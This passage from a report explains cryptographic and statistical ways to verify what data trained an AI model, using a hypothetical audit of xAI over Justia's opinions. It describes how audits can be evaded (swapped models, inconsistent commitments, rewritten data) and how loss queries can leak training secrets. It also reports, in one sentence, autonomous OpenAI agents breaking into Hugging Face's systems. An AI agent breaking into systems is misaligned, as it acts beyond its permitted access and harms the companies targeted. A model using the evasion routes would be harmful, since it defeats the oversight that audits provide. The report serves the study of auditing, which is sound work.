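A regulator could use such proofs for dataset inference on Justia's collection. Proving the losses on 4,500 opinions and as many comparison texts would take one GPU four to six days for the smaller models and about two weeks for the largest. The method stops a developer from returning false losses or switching to another model for the audit. But it proves only the score, so a low loss is still weak evidence of membership, and the test still needs well-matched non-members.

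### Comparing two datasets that both stay private

If the developer has made a cryptographic commitment to its training data, a lookup can replace the statistical test. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) uses a Merkle tree, in which every hash summarizes the two hashes below it and the top hash serves as the commitment. Such a tree can be built so that each item's hash determines its place at the bottom. To prove that an item is in the dataset, the developer reveals the hashes along the path from that place to the top, and the questioner recalculates the top hash. To prove that an item is absent, the developer shows that its place is empty.

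Sun and Zhang tested this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Checking 1,000 images took about 0.05 seconds if none were in the dataset and 17 seconds if all were. The answers were always correct, and the questioner learned nothing about the other images. The method is one of the few that can support a claim that data was left out of training, but it detects only exact copies. A trusted verifier, such as a government agency, must first confirm that the developer really trained the model on the committed data.

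In these lookups the questioner has to show the developer its items. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, keeps both datasets private. Its example is a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records, and that would break privacy law if it handed those records to an auditor. The protocol has three parties:

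1. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records on a public ledger.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and, after training, a proof that it calculated every update correctly from that data.
3. The auditor checks the updates. For each training record, it also checks a proof that the record is, or is not, in the bank's committed set.

The auditor sees no records from either side. In tests on credit card data, the check identified every training record that came from the bank and never flagged any other. With the largest settings (23 features per customer and batches of 256), proving one update took about 3 seconds and verifying it took about half a second. Each membership check adds 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes. If the same check worked on documents, ten million of them would take about 12.5 hours and 200 gigabytes.

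The main limitation is the training proof, which in Sharma's version covers only linear and logistic regression, models far simpler than neural networks. A dishonest company could also cheat, because the protocol doesn't check that the company uses the same data throughout. The company commits to its data twice, once by column for the training proof and once by row for the comparison with the bank. It could prove that it trained correctly on the stolen records and then submit clean ones for the comparison. Sharma considers fixing this the most urgent future work.

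The method would also protect Justia's collection less well than the bank's. As with a published training record, a small change to a copied opinion would hide it. A competitor with its own copy of an opinion could also presumably look it up among the company's public fingerprints. Few outsiders could do this with the bank's records, because they would have to guess a complete record.

### A cheap test first, cryptography on appeal

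*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check proportions in the training data, such as the share of women in a set of X-ray images, rather than whether the data included a particular collection. It combines a fast, unreliable test with a slow, dependable one. In the fast test, the verifier trains many small models on data with the required proportion and many on data without it. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from the weights in their first layer, and then classifies the developer's model.

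The slow test uses secret sharing. The developer splits every number in its data into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two independent companies. For example, 37 could become 81 and 56, which add up to 137, or 37 modulo 100. Neither company can learn anything from its own part, but together they can calculate the proportion and repeat the training. The verifier has to trust them not to pool what they hold. Protocols that withstand cheating participants are much more expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer network with such a protocol could require sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

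The verifier can combine the two tests in two ways. If it sets the fast test to wrongly accept only 5% of dishonest developers, honest ones will sometimes fail, and they can appeal to the slow test. If it sets the fast test to wrongly reject only 5% of honest developers, it needs no appeals but must use the slow test to spot-check some of the developers that pass. Suppose 100 developers passed and five of them were dishonest. Spot-checking 20 would catch one on average, with a 32% chance of catching none.

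The regulator could treat xAI the same way. It could start with dataset inference, whose main problem is false positives, and let xAI appeal a positive result through a sealed search of the data. Most developers would then never have to bring their data in for a search.

### How much the answers give away

All of these methods protect the inputs but still reveal the result. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if one outcome was more likely than the other. For example, if there was a 5% chance that xAI had used Justia's collection, the result carries 0.29 bits on average. Allowing "inconclusive" as a third result raises the maximum to 1.58 bits, and reporting a p-value or an exact loss can reveal much more.

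Many small answers can together reveal a lot, especially if the questioner chooses the questions well. The rival in the earlier example wants to know which of 1,000 collections a developer used, and starts with 286 bits of uncertainty. Twenty questions about single collections would reveal about 6 bits. If each question instead asked whether the developer used any of a different group of 14 collections, the chance of a yes would be about 51%, so each answer would reveal almost a full bit and twenty would reveal about 20 bits. A budget therefore has to limit both the number and the kind of questions the verifier may ask.

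The same applies to zero-knowledge proofs, which hide the inputs but not the results. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor learns the model's loss on every text it submits. Someone who knew all but the last four digits of a phone number in the training data could find the rest, without seeing the weights, by submitting all 10,000 versions and checking which had the lowest loss. At 41 seconds per proof, this would take less than five days.

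The simplest protection is to agree on the questions beforehand. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a six-day investigation by three outside researchers at OpenAI's offices, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Fixing the questions keeps investigators from searching for unrelated secrets, but it also stops them from following up on anything unexpected. In statistical testing, it also prevents the verifier from trying twenty tests and reporting only the one that worked.

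More data and computing power can sometimes make up for more limited access to a model. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits and found that data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a small classifier treats two groups differently. But access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting when a developer had tampered with its answers. A regulator who suspects xAI of answering an audit dishonestly should therefore not accept more queries in exchange for less access.

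### Hiding the verifier's texts from the developer

The verifier's own secrets, such as planted canaries, need protection too. Zero-knowledge proofs of loss do not hide them from the developer, who must know the text to compute the loss. Having the developer commit to the weights before seeing the texts protects only the current audit, so the verifier needs fresh texts for the next one.

A sealed facility easily keeps the verifier's texts from the developer, since both sides bring their material to the facility. Secure hardware could do the same if the verifier encrypted its texts so that only the chip could read them. The prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues doesn't do this, and its incoming data first goes to a disk that the developer controls. In the Delft protocol, the bank reveals only a commitment.

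Both sides can also use commitments so that neither can adapt to the other's choices. The regulator publishes a commitment to its list of texts, xAI then publishes one to its weights, and the facility opens both commitments at the same time.

### What a commitment does not cover

Even if xAI committed to a dataset without Justia's opinions and a perfect proof showed that this dataset produced Grok's weights, Justia's collection could still have contributed in ways the proof does not cover.

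Grok could have learned from Justia's opinions without their appearing in xAI's commitment if its training started from a model that had already learned from them. ZKAudit allows training to start from a public pre-trained model, and proofs of fine-tuning always start from an existing one. xAI could also have used a second model to rewrite the opinions and then trained Grok on the new versions, which a search for the originals would miss.

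A developer could also describe its data falsely. A commitment fixes a file's contents but doesn't show where they came from, so a file labelled as material from the courts' own websites could hold Justia's copies. According to Balan, Learney and Wood's *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), existing methods do not fully verify how developers turn raw material into a training set, and as of 2025 nobody had linked proofs of every stage, from raw data to the model's answers. Without proof that customers' answers come from the same model, xAI could also complete the other proofs for one model and offer its customers another.

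Better records of where data comes from would help with inclusion claims. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes trusted programs that fetch a web page and certify which site it came from. xAI could use one to prove that it obtained its judicial opinions from the courts, but proving that it never visited Justia through an ordinary connection would require someone to watch every connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the link between a data centre and the outside world and captures all the traffic for later checks. It could reveal an undeclared dataset that arrived over the network while the device was running, but not data that was already inside or that someone carried in on a disk.
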